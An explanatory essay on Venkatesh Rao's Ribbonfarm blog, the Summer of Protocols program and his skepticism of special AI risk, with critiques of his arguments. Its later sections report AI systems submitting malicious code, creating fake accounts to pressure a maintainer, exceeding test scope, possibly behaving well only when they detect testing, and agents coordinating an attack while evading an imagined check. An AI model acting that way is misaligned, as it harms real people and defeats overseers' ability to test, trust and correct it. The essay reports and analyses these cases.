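# Ribbonfarm and Venkatesh Rao's Skepticism of AI Risk

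## What are Ribbonfarm and Summer of Protocols?

Ribbonfarm was an essay blog on technology, organizations and culture that Venkatesh Rao, an engineer turned consultant and writer, ran from July 2007 to November 2024. About sixty people wrote for it, and in the 2010s its readers formed a small scene with an annual gathering. Summer of Protocols is a research program that Rao directed from 2023, with funding from the Ethereum Foundation. It studies protocols, which are shared rules or procedures, from handwashing to internet standards, that let many parties coordinate. Rao also criticizes the view that AI poses a special kind of danger to humanity. He published most of that criticism in a newsletter, now named Contraptions, that began as a separate project in 2015.

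### Rao and the blog

According to the biography in Lifestyle Laboratories' *Venkatesh Rao*, Rao earned a doctorate in aerospace engineering at the University of Michigan in 2003, studied command and control systems as a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and worked at a Xerox research center from 2006 to 2011. Since then he has supported himself through independent consulting and writing. In *Many Act 2 Games are Afoot* (2026), Rao writes that he has advised Tenstorrent, a startup that designs AI chips, since 2019, but that confidentiality agreements keep him from discussing the work. He therefore has inside knowledge of part of the AI industry and income from it, and both affect his standing as a commentator on AI.

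The blog's name comes from eighteenth-century Detroit, where farms ran back two or three miles from the river in strips a few hundred yards wide. Rao wanted a similarly thin slice of the web's attention, according to Ribbonfarm's *History*. His first tagline was "experiments in refactored perception". Programmers refactor code by reorganizing it without changing what it does, and Rao meant to do something similar to ways of seeing the world.

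Two early essays show the method. In "The Gervais Principle" (October 2009), the post that made the blog well known, Rao treats the sitcom *The Office* as a theory of the firm. In this theory, "sociopaths" at the top promote the "clueless" into middle management as a buffer between themselves and the "losers", who get a bad deal for their work. In "A Big Little Idea Called Legibility" (July 2010), he takes from the political scientist James C. Scott the idea that planners who fail to understand a complex reality tend to blame the reality and impose a tidier one, which then breaks down.

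Both essays take a few vivid categories from one source and apply them very widely. In the description of his newsletter, Rao openly admits to building speculative theories on "questionable assumptions, flimsy evidence", and his only defense is that the results have often enough been entertaining food for thought. That defense is fair for an essay about a sitcom, but it is weaker for claims about whether a technology is dangerous, because a reader needs the theory behind them to be true.

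Rao started Ribbonfarm on July 4, 2007, judging by the anniversary he marked in *Five Years of Blogging* (2012), and wrote it alone for about four years. In 2011 he drove across the United States to promote a book, hosted a few dozen meetups and field trips for readers along the way, and began to take guest posts. Kevin Simler wrote on the economics of social status, the physicist Brian Skinner made a picture-book introduction to quantum field theory, and Renee DiResta wrote on online information warfare. Sarah Perry, who wrote mostly about ritual, became a contributing editor in January 2015. By Rao's count in *Ribbonfarm Resurrected* (2026), he wrote 875 of the 1,116 posts and Perry wrote 45, but other people wrote four of the ten that spread most widely.

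The meetups turned into Refactor Camp, an annual "unconference" of short talks and open discussion. Ribbonfarm's *Refactor Camp* lists seven editions between 2012 and 2019, with none in 2017. The first was at the San Francisco Zoo, the 2018 one in Austin was about blockchains, and the last, in Santa Monica in June 2019, drew about 120 people. The scene faded after that, which Rao attributes largely to his own declining social energy.

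Rao announced Ribbonfarm's retirement in October 2024, with his fiftieth birthday, November 13, as the last day for new posts. In the notice (Ribbonfarm, 2024), he wrote that nothing specific had forced the decision and that it had been brewing for a couple of years. More broadly, he argued that the age of blogs had ended and that readers had moved from public social media to the private group chats and Discord servers he had named the "cozyweb" in 2019. He also suggested, half-seriously, that low interest rates had made venture capital cheap, that this capital had given bloggers free distribution through services like Twitter, and that the free distribution ended when rates rose. The blog had already slowed to 16 posts in 2023, from about two a week at the start (Rao, 2023, *2023 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Roundup*).

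Ribbonfarm ended with 1,133 posts and nearly two million words, according to its *For New Readers*, though the archive lists 1,117 posts and Rao counts 1,116. In April 2026, Rao relaunched the site as a permanent read-only archive. It has a chatbot, vgr_zirp, which answers questions by retrieving passages from the blog, Rao's books of the period and his old Twitter posts. Rao expected people to use the chatbot mainly to explore the archive, but he found that this was the second most common use, after using it as a cheaper alternative to hiring him as a consultant.

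### The newsletter

Rao started the newsletter in 2015 as Breaking Smart. He renamed it Ribbonfarm Studio around 2019, when he moved it to the publishing platform Substack, and Contraptions in October 2024. Rao (2024) explained that he wanted to make it less dependent on the blog he had just retired, and that it had always been about contraptions "both literal and metaphoric", including political systems.

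Rao's Substack newsletter is the best place to start for his views on AI. In its later years, the blog was closer to a personal notebook, with fiction experiments and philosophical journal entries, while the newsletter covered technology. Rao published 45 issues of the newsletter in 2023, two thirds of them in two series, one on protocols and one titled Mediocre Computing. When he posted on the blog that year about language after AI, he remarked that the subject probably belonged in his ongoing AI writing on Substack. "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism", his main argument against special fears of AI, appeared in the newsletter in 2022.

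Since September 5, 2026, the newsletter has been what Rao calls "fully AI-native". He uses AI, usually ChatGPT, at every stage, including the prose, and no longer marks which essays it helped write. He says he stands behind the text as he always did. He began experimenting with AI-assisted writing in 2025, so readers who want his unassisted wording on AI are safest with essays from before that year.

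### Summer of Protocols

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement without a central operator. The Ethereum Foundation, which helps maintain it, commissioned Summer of Protocols in late 2022 because it wanted to understand protocols better and learn how to manage them, according to the program's own history. Rao remembers the program starting as a narrow consulting job about Ethereum's growth problems. One problem was ossification, where a protocol becomes harder to change as more people depend on it, and the group discussing it soon noticed the same problem in protocols unrelated to blockchains. Rao (2023), in *Summer of Protocols*, said the aim was to connect the crypto world's conversations about protocols to similar ones elsewhere. Summer of Protocols (2023) gave another reason in its call for applicants: most engineers enter their profession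 without ever having read a protocol specification, so critical protocols can grow fragile while few people are paying attention.

Rao ran the first season, from May 1 to August 31, 2023, with Tim Beiko and Josh Davis of the foundation. More than 300 people applied and 33 got in, three of them with their own funding, according to Protocolized's *Permissionless Moonshots*. Other pages from the program give totals of 30 and 34. The organizers found that money limited them less than their own time and the difficulty of choosing people who would work well together. Core researchers worked full-time for 18 weeks, and affiliates joined part-time for the last nine. Summer of Protocols advertised tentative stipends of $2,500 a week for core researchers and half that for affiliates, or about $45,000 and $11,000 for the season.

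The topics ranged widely. Summer of Protocols' *Retrospectus* (2023) lists a case study of the dead social network Orkut, an anonymous piece on China's 2022 Covid protests, and David Lang's history of standards, among others. The program published the results under an open license as the Protocol Kit, a set of around 80 essays, games, posters and artworks, and mailed out 512 printed copies in ring binders. Rao acknowledges that he significantly influenced which projects got money and how the research went, and that much of the output reflects his own interests.

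Later seasons moved from theory toward practice. For the 2024 season, Rao (2024) offered $90,000 grants to teams of two who would try to improve a real protocol, and $1,000 microgrants for stories, memes and infographics. He required applicants to post their proposals for public comment. Six teams received the large grants. In 2025 the program paid eleven university professors to develop courses. By mid-2025 it had spent about $2.5 million and had some 70 alumni.

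Its newsletter, Protocolized, became a magazine in early 2025. In the first issue, *Strange New Rules*, the editors announced a genre they hoped to start, called "protocol fiction". They drew on the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's distinction that science fiction is about strange rules that apply to everybody, while fantasy is about special people whom the universe singles out. They complained that Silicon Valley, despite building technology, tells itself fantasies about great men. By 2026 the magazine had published more than 40 stories and three anthologies in the genre.

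In 2026 the program left the Ethereum Foundation and became the Protocol Institute. Timber Stinson-Schroff, a researcher from the first cohort, is its managing director, and Rao is director of research. The program had cost about $1 million a year, and the foundation had paid nearly all of it. Rao wrote that the foundation's parting grant would last only to the end of 2026, and he hoped to raise $1.5 to $2 million for 2027. In *Introducing the Blygger Protocol*, Rao, Sathe and Mathews (2026) released the institute's first protocol on November 13, a system for social publishing that combines two existing web standards. It had about 30 users. They called it a mild embarrassment that they had studied and promoted protocols for four years without shipping one.

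### The founding essay

The program began from a pilot study, *The Unreasonable Sufficiency of Protocols*, which Rao wrote with Beiko and four others from the Ethereum community and released in March 2023. The paper contrasts pessimistic textbook models of cooperation with everyday experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Yet millions of drivers share the roads every day, and most arrive safely. Rao and his coauthors explain this by arguing that people have found protocols, which they define loosely as fairly simple, codified behaviors that produce good-enough outcomes for all once enough participants adopt them.

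The important part of that definition is that protocols require little of the people who use them. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma meet repeatedly and follow a rule called tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. A player who betrays the other is now betrayed in the next round, so steady cooperation becomes the better policy even for a selfish player. Neither player needs to be kind or clever. Rao and colleagues hold that good protocols generally work this way, putting workable solutions within reach of ordinary, fallible people and limiting the harm that the vicious or stupid can do. The title adapts that of a 1960 article by the physicist Eugene Wigner on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics. On this view, protocols are unreasonably *sufficient* because they solve more of a problem than their size would suggest.

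Rao's favorite example in *In Search of Hardness* (December 2023) is a cash machine. If the machine pays out before returning the card, customers sometimes take the money and leave the card behind. The machine therefore holds back the cash until the customer has taken the card. Only the order of the two steps has changed, but customers now have to take their cards to get the money they want, so the bank doesn't need to rely on a sign or on their memory.

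Rao says the reordering adds "hardness", a term he takes from his co-author Josh Stark. Something is hard in this sense if it makes some part of the future dependable enough to build on. Examples include diamonds, constitutions and well-designed cryptographic systems. Rao describes protocols as hardness that people engineer deliberately.

Protocols can also go wrong, and email is one of the founding essay's examples. The rules still allow anyone to run an email server, but spam made that impractical because the large providers built filters that only organizations of their size could keep up with. A system that began as open and decentralized now depends on a handful of companies.

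Rao and colleagues list ten ways in which good protocols are "sufficient", such as being learnable enough or defensible enough against attack. They acknowledge the most obvious objection, which is that the list may look close to tautological because a protocol that failed on these counts would not have survived for anyone to study. They answer that nothing guarantees a workable solution to a coordination problem, so the existence of so many solutions needs explaining. That is reasonable, but the essay argues from examples, and it would need a count of failures to show that success is surprisingly common.

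A related problem is that the word "protocol" is so broad. The authors apply it to handshakes, dinner etiquette, climate treaties and the Bitcoin network, and call it an unusually nebulous category. Ten months later Rao wrote that almost everything can count as a protocol, and that the researchers still disagreed about definitions after spending a good part of the summer on them. He considers the disagreement productive. The authors also disclose that they have a stake in Ethereum and that its history and priorities shaped their treatment.

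The sharpest doubts about protocols as a force for good came from within the first cohort. In *Dangerous Protocols*, Asparouhova challenges the hope that protocols will free people from the platforms that govern their online lives. She grants that protocols allow more customization than platforms, but explains in her working notes that she chose to study them as systems of social control and to ask whether they help or hinder human agency. At the program's retreat, she came up with "Kafka protocols", a thought experiment about rules that trap the people who live under them. Rao and colleagues had already acknowledged that bad protocols can persist long enough to do lasting damage, though they expect better ones to replace them in most cases. Rao has since used the term "Kafka protocols" with approval.

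### Rationalists, effective altruists and the alignment problem

Rao's writing on AI is largely an argument with the rationalist community, a network of writers and researchers that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006, and LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to correct for known cognitive biases and to hold beliefs as probabilities that they revise with evidence. They also did much to start the study of AI risk. Ribbonfarm shared readers with this network, as well as a few writers, including David Manheim and Jacob Falkovich. People often class Rao as a "postrationalist", a loose label for writers who are close to the rationalists but reject parts of their outlook.

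Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It developed around Oxford from about 2009 and at first focused on global poverty. Many of its members later concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good because so many future lives are at stake. EA donors now fund much AI safety work.

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, especially when it is more capable than they are. Developers cannot write the intended goal directly into a modern system, so they train it on examples and ratings. The system may learn to score well on those while aiming at something else.

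Many rationalists expect advanced AI to be catastrophic because they combine that difficulty with two other claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could be far more capable than any human and still pursue something of no value to people. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and prevent its operators from switching it off. If a system with the wrong goal outclassed everyone who might stop it, humanity would not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other rationalists think that outcome is much less likely.

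In his December 2023 essay on hardness, Rao dismissed alignment as a "fragile, narrow, overly restrictive, and ultimately doomed formulation" of a broader class of protocol problems. He predicted that work on protocols would do far more for AI safety than other approaches, including some that he called "theologically inspired". As an example, he cited a project from the first Summer of Protocols in which Eric Alston and his collaborators studied killswitch protocols, a direction he called potentially fruitful.

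## Why does Rao call special fears of AI nonsensical, and does the argument hold?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), Rao lists several ways AI could do harm. A program might misread X-rays, a bad software update might disable a whole fleet of cars, and drones might kill more efficiently than guns. He calls these normal engineering risks, which are hard to manage but not new in kind. He rejects any "special" fear of AI, above all the fear that a superintelligent system will pursue its own goals at humanity's expense, and compares it to the fear of ghosts. In his view, the people who warn of such a system have not described anything definite enough to call probable or improbable.

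### The argument

Rao blames the confusion on what he calls hyperanthropomorphism, which means crediting AI with "super" versions of human traits that nobody has defined well. His examples of these "pseudo-traits" are sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He grants that the terms refer vaguely to something real and that some philosophers use them carefully, but he thinks most popular discussion of AI uses them too loosely to support an argument.

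To give the words a firmer footing, Rao turns to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote about what it is like for a bat to be a bat. There is something it is like to be a bat, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Rao shortens this property to "SIILTBness". His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. AI poses ordinary engineering risks, and ordinary risk management can deal with them.
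2. A special fear of AI needs an entity with "super" versions of human traits, such as superintelligence.
3. Such traits mean something only if there is something it is like to be the entity that has them.
4. There is something it is like to be an entity only if it has "worldlike" experience. This is experience that a real world has structured well enough for the entity to tell itself apart from its surroundings.
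5. An AI could get such experience by being situated (having a location and a boundary) and embodied (having a body that it tries to preserve). It cannot get it from text and images scraped from the internet.
6. Developers train the systems that people fear, such as the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, on scraped text and images.
7. Special fears of those systems, or of larger versions of them, are therefore meaningless.

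Rao supports the claim about internet data by comparing it with what an infant sees. Nearby things are solid and within reach, distant things look flat, and the view changes in predictable ways as the child moves. These regularities let the child work out where its body ends and the world begins. Rao describes the internet as a "random junk-heap" of recorded sensations, with no distance, body or physics connecting them. Training on it might produce something like a dream, he says, but not a self in a world. If that is right, more chips and more data would not produce one either. He compares the idea of a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the color blue.

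### The salamander and the bus schedule

Rao accepts Strong AI, roughly the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, for the sake of argument. He does not believe it, but he doesn't want his case to rest only on denying that machines could have experience. He then imagines someone replacing the neurons in a salamander's brain, one by one, with silicon circuits that do the same job, which produces robot A. He calls this the Salamander of Theseus, after the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship once its owners have replaced every plank. Someone also builds a silicon brain of the same design all at once, which produces robot B.

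Rao does not find it obvious whether either robot has experience. Perhaps the replacement slowly killed the animal and left two "zombies", which act like salamanders but feel nothing. Or perhaps A has experience and B, which behaves much the same, has none. He sees no good reason why experience must disappear during the replacement, or why it could not, so he stays open to the idea that a computer could have it.

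Rao uses a salamander because salamanders are not clever. If a machine at that level might have experience, then experience has little to do with intelligence, and computing power is not what today's AI lacks. That seems fair, but the example also weakens his argument. Robots A and B behave alike whether or not B feels anything, which suggests that a machine's behavior, including harmful behavior such as biting someone, may not depend on its experience.

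AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself until it could beat the best humans. Rao thinks people treat such programs as proof that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They reason that a person thinks two moves ahead and the program thinks thirty, so the program has more of the same ability. Rao replies that, by this measure, a printed bus schedule thinks a thousand moves ahead and is "smarter" than anyone who cannot memorize it.

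This is a good argument against inferring general intelligence from a single number, but it works less well as a comparison with AI. In the LessWrong thread on *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, one commenter pointed out that when roadworks force a diversion, the schedule becomes wrong and cannot correct itself. A system worth worrying about would detect the diversion and make a new plan. People can test for that ability without knowing what, if anything, the system feels.

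Near the end of the essay, Rao also concedes that AlphaGo Zero might have had a very limited worldlike experience, because it learned from the results of its own moves. He allows that if someone trained an AI on vast amounts of well-structured sensory data and then greatly increased its powers, there might be a coherent alignment problem that deserved special attention. He thinks reaching that point is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

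Given that second concession, the fear is meaningful, because some possible AI would pose a special problem. The disagreement is then about how likely such an AI is, and the essay contains very little evidence for its estimate of "about as likely as ghosts."

### Byrnes's question and Rao's answer

Steven Byrnes, who writes on the safety of brain-like AI, raised this weakness in the LessWrong thread. He argued that if only an AI with a robot body can become a powerful agent, people will sooner or later train one that has a body. Byrnes admitted he had skimmed the essay, but his objection does not depend on the parts he might have missed.

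Byrnes also drafted a question for Rao, which another reader posted under the essay because only paying subscribers could comment there. He asked whether Rao believed that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would not be able to. Byrnes rejected all three answers. He argued that "never" is a very long time, that nobody has solved the alignment problem, and that developers could eventually run something like the mathematician John von Neumann's brain a hundred times faster and in billions of copies.

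Rao mostly answered that it would not be able to. He said that even his own route to such an AI was full of "massively unlikely developments", and that an AI with full experience would automatically have properties that made aligning it a normal engineering matter, closer to "aligning" with sharks or the Covid virus. He argued that a hundred times more computation doesn't make an agent a hundred times more effective, because the difficulty lies in dealing with reality. He suspected that the benefits level off and that humans are already near the limit, which might partly explain why evolution has not produced anything smarter.

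Diminishing returns to intelligence are plausible. Many problems require waiting for an experiment to finish or for other people to act, and thinking faster does little to shorten either wait. But Rao's argument depends on the stronger claim that humans are already close to the ceiling. Evolution is poor evidence for that, because brains use a lot of energy and have to fit through a birth canal, limits that do not apply to a data center. The comparison with Covid isn't very reassuring either, since the virus killed millions of people despite having no intelligence.

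Another critic in the comments argued that an AI would not need superior intelligence to be dangerous. Most people could not take over a government because they would need to coordinate with others without getting arrested, but software can copy itself, and the copies share a purpose. The critic thought that copies of one skilled human hacker, running on rented servers, could disable most of the world's computers, and offered that as a lower bound on the danger. Rao replied that everything in the scenario was "well within the scope" of normal engineering risk management, like reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The critic objected that humanity survives a meltdown and can do things differently next time. By then Rao considered the debate largely futile and was content to wait and see who was right.

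Much of this dispute is about what "normal" means. Rao's list of normal risks includes nuclear weapons, which he says "can end the world", so a risk can be normal in his sense and still threaten everyone. Governments also manage nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections that they don't need for bridges. Even if Rao is right that AI risk is normal, the risk may not be small, and ordinary safety measures may not be enough.

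### Does the danger depend on experience?

A longer response on LessWrong in 2022 discussed this problem in detail. Its author first pointed out that alignment researchers' arguments don't mention experience. That year Ajeya Cotra had described a future model trained with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. Such training would reward long-term planning and creative solutions, and the model would learn how its trainers think. It might then learn to look helpful while pursuing a different goal.

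Richard Ngo had made a similar argument in the language of deep learning. In his account, a model first forms internal representations, which he calls its "goals", of outcomes that tend to bring high reward. It then learns enough about its situation to score well in training even when its goals differ from what the trainers want. Eventually it becomes too capable for people to supervise and pursues those goals through longer and larger plans. Both accounts were forecasts that could have been wrong, but neither required the model to feel anything.

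A defender of Rao could say that words like "goal" and "deceive" reintroduce the pseudo-traits. Rao does accuse his opponents of using "intention" for everything from a thermostat to a god. But he also accepts that a thermostat has a simple and perfectly meaningful kind of intention, because it keeps a room at a set temperature. Ngo defines goals in a similarly practical way. If a thermostat's intention makes sense without experience, Rao needs to explain at what point a more complicated system's intention requires it.

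The response then questioned the comparison with normal engineering. Bridges mostly fail one at a time, and engineers learn from each collapse. Its author, who had worked in financial markets for 18 years, thought trading algorithms were the closest of Rao's examples to advanced AI. Even senior managers often do not understand how their firms make trading decisions, and a failure at one firm can spread to others in ways that nobody foresaw. Companies would probably also deploy AI very widely, for profit or to keep up with rivals. If the first badly misaligned system were already in use everywhere, people might not get the chance to recover and fix it. The author called this possible but did not claim to show it was likely. But Rao's position depends on people being able to correct their mistakes, and he gives no reason to rule out a failure they could not correct.

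Rao's argument therefore depends on the claim that "super" traits mean nothing without experience. If experience means feeling, as it does in Nagel, the claim may be true of words like "sentience" but has little to do with danger, because a system without feelings can still make and carry out harmful plans. If experience means having a good model of the world and of one's own place in it, it is much more plausible that effective action requires it. Byrnes guessed that this was roughly what Rao had in mind. But the claim is then about what AI systems can do, and tests can confirm or refute it.

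### The evidence from 2026

If scraped data cannot teach a model about space and distance, models should struggle with simple visual tasks, and to some extent they do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related questions correctly on each of four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

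These results only weakly support Rao. Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so it can't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Poor image processing could explain the errors just as well as the lack of a self. The models have also become far more capable without bodies. In 2022, a LessWrong commenter wanted to know where Rao thought machine intelligence would stop, and gave proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as one example of a possible limit. Kelly and colleagues now include a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics, among the recent advances of language models.

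Unreliability also protects us less than it might seem, because an attacker may need a system to succeed only once, while a hospital needs it to get things right every time. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the top five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough for credit.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a more direct test of what AI systems can do. AISI (2026) reported that in July, during a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

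Mythos 5 has no body, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone, yet it kept up a deceptive plan against real people over many steps. AISI could describe and respond to this behavior without deciding whether Mythos 5 has subjective experience. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI's intentions must be anchored in experience before anyone can meaningfully worry about them.

One part of the follow-up fits Rao's picture surprisingly well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Rao had written in 2022 that an AI trained on incoherent data might form "fantastical models of reality" and become dangerous, though more like a psychotic stranger with a brick than a superintelligence. A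 model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is close to that description. But Mythos 5 was much more skilled than the stranger, and its confusion is only part of the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

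All this is evidence about capability and behavior. On the separate question of whether the risk is special, the incident gives Rao some support. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards. In some runs, a setup error also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. A human maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI's main remedies were tighter network controls, live monitoring and better-designed tests, which any competent security engineer might have suggested. But AISI also judged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, and because people were vigilant.

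Another finding is harder to fit into normal engineering. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. Engineers normally find a fault, fix it and test again, which works because a bridge carries a load the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. If an AI behaves well because it recognizes a test, passing the test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave afterward.

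### Rao on a similar incident

In August 2026, Rao published *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (Rao, 2026) in the AI-assisted section of his newsletter. It discusses a different incident, which happened in July. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a poorly secured test exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

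The title refers to James Thurber's 1939 story about a man whose ordinary errands set off heroic daydreams. In what Rao calls the Mitty effect, a small but real cue brings a familiar story to mind, and people mistake details of the story for evidence. He thinks this happened to the agents. They wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and they organized large efforts to get around this imaginary check. He thinks it also happened to commentators. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilization with leaders and sacrifice. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the episode confirmed long-standing predictions, and Rao complains that Mowshowitz counted even the agents' mistaken belief as a sign of sophisticated reasoning.

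Rao is nearly as critical of skeptics who saw only a security failure. He argues that the ordinary methods used in the individual break-ins do not make the organization among the agents ordinary. He says the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some degree organized themselves, though nobody has shown that they invented their own ultimate goal.

This is a more useful way to discuss AI risk than the 2022 essay's approach. Rao still objects to crediting the agents with excitement or loyalty, but he no longer asks anyone to show that AI systems have experiences before discussing what they might do. He proposes an experiment in which people fix the security mistakes, give a large number of agents a safe way to share messages, and see whether they organize again. If they do, poor security would explain how the agents got out, but not why they worked together.

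## How does Rao think AI should be understood instead?

Rao was looking for alternatives to the idea of superintelligence before he wrote "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism". He has proposed several since, and he rarely drops an old one when he thinks of a new one. They all reflect his suspicion that "intelligence" is the wrong thing to measure.

### Mediocrity and accumulated time

In *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre* (2018), Rao calls the idea of an arms race between human and machine intelligence ill-posed. He thinks people will survive alongside AI by being more mediocre than it, rather than smarter. By mediocrity he means refusing to optimize fully for the current game, to keep something in reserve in case the game changes. The great predatory dinosaurs were excellent at being dinosaurs but died out after the asteroid hit, while some middling ones that could glide a little survived and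 evolved into birds.

In the comments, readers found a weak point in Rao's argument. Specialists outcompete generalists in a stable environment, and may eliminate them long before any asteroid arrives.

Rao also conceded that computers can be mediocre in his sense. Programs had exploited rounding errors in simulated worlds to get free energy, or rewritten the rules of a game from the inside. He found this more interesting than chess but not yet threatening. One reader replied that a program, unlike a mediocre person, pushes a loophole to the limit once it discovers one. Alignment researchers worry about this behavior.

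*Superhistory, Not Superintelligence* (2021) measures AI in terms of time. When Magnus Carlsen beat Viswanathan Anand at chess in 2013, he was 21 years younger than Anand but had grown up playing against chess programs. Rao thinks this gave Carlsen the experience of a much older player, and puts Carlsen's effective age at 200, a number Rao admits he made up.

Rao argues that machines can pool raw data, while people can pass on only their conclusions. A fleet of self-driving cars can learn from every mile that any of them drives. Training on so much data takes enormous computers, but the finished model needs much less computing power to run, so ordinary people can use the experience stored in it. Rao calls this "Artificial Time".

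That explains well why a model can be useful without resembling a genius, but it gives us little reason to think AI is less formidable. A system that gains decades of experience in a week could outplay people whether we call it intelligent or just very old. Carlsen benefited from the programs' experience because he was the one playing, but an AI agent can use that experience itself.

### Mediocre computing

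Two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rao said in *The Dawn of Mediocre Computing* (December 2022) that computers could now write as well as the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks. He was making fun of Brooks, but he seriously believed that matching a mediocre person is the right standard for AI in what he calls "realish" domains.

A realish domain lies somewhere between a board game and a wilderness. Its rules don't cover everything, and nobody can say exactly what earns its rewards, but people have made it comfortable enough that a mediocre performance is enough to survive. City streets are an example. Unlike on a chessboard, something unexpected can appear there, such as a child running into the road. A robotaxi might earn enough to sustain itself in a city with charging stations and repair shops, but in a forest it would be as helpless as most modern humans.

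Rao distinguishes "excellent computing" from "mediocre computing". Excellent computing is the attempt to beat the best human at something like chess, which has a best player. Nobody knows how to run a contest for the best writer or the best general, and most people who write for a living only have to do it well enough to keep doing it. Mediocre computing is the attempt to match them. Rao insists that it is harder than excellent computing, and more useful.

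In *Computing as an Infinite Game*, Rao adds robotics and virtual worlds to the category. He borrows the writer James Carse's distinction between finite games, which people play to win, and infinite games, which they play to keep playing. A robot has to cope with surroundings that can change arbitrarily, so it has no final position to reach.

Rao includes crypto in the category because he considers language and money the two most important realish domains. Language models automate work with words and blockchains automate work with money, both imperfectly. He suspects a much deeper connection, calls the two technologies "mathematical evil twins", and compares unifying them to unifying relativity with quantum mechanics. His evidence is thin. He points out that AI can produce fake videos and cryptography can authenticate real ones, and that machine learning can find flaws in crypto code. These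 are useful ways to combine the tools, but they aren't evidence of shared mathematics. Rao admits he is "not even mediocre" at computer science and hopes his wrong answers will annoy better minds into finding the right ones.

Rao makes his most specific claim about the pair in *The Mediocre Computing Trilemma* (February 2023). He argues that a system can have any two of three properties, but not all three: forgivability, unguessability and permissionlessness. Roughly, forgivability means people can recover from mistakes, unguessability means secrets stay secret, and permissionlessness means anyone can take part without asking.

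Anyone can create a digital wallet on a blockchain, and a random key that nobody can feasibly guess protects the money in it. But if the owner loses the key, the money is permanently inaccessible, because no one can forgive the mistake. A bank can reset a lost password, but customers need its permission to open an account.

Rao sees AI as the opposite of crypto. AI companies train on public data without permission unless its owner has restricted access to it, and they expect to create so much value that people will forgive them afterward.

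Rao believes these constraints are built into the technologies at the lowest level, so they will reshape human relations whatever people want. His own AI example makes that doubtful, because courts, legislators and the people who own the data can each refuse to forgive a company for taking it.

### A camera pointed at latent space

Rao thinks generative AI is mainly an instrument for seeing, whereas people think of it as an engine that produces text and pictures. He makes this argument in "A Camera, Not an Engine" (December 2023). The title reverses that of *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a 2006 book about financial economics by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that financial models influence markets as well as record how they behave. For instance, once traders began to use a formula for pricing options, market prices moved closer to the formula.

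The camera points at latent space, the internal mathematical space in which a trained model represents its data, with similar things close together. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a lighthouse in fog, in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. The model converts the words into numbers that work a bit like coordinates. They pick out a region where lighthouses, fog and woodblock prints meet, even if no artist has ever made such a print. The model then produces a picture from that region with some randomness, so the same words can give a different picture next time. Changing "fog" to "storm" turns the camera slightly, and asking for an oil painting turns it further. Like a photographer, the user chooses where to look and which results to keep, without drawing anything.

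Rao, who studied space telescopes for his doctorate, prefers to compare prompting to aiming a telescope. In *A Camera, Not an Engine II* (June 2026), he writes that his prompts are more like the coordinates an astronomer enters to point the telescope at the right object, and are not themselves the thoughts he wants to think.

The camera comparison explains well what a user does and why two people can get such different results from one model. But a photograph of a lighthouse is evidence that the lighthouse was there, while a generated picture is evidence only about the model its developer built and the data used to train it.

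AI is also an engine in MacKenzie's sense, because its output changes the world it depicts. People publish what models generate, and developers then train new models on a web that contains it. Rao has worried about "model collapse", in which models get worse from training on generated text, although he thinks developers are getting better at filtering it out.

### Agents and playable domains

AI agents seem to fit the camera theory badly. An agent pursues a task over many steps and may write and run code or send messages. In the sequel, Rao admits that agents look more like engines at first sight and that his original essay didn't properly account for them.

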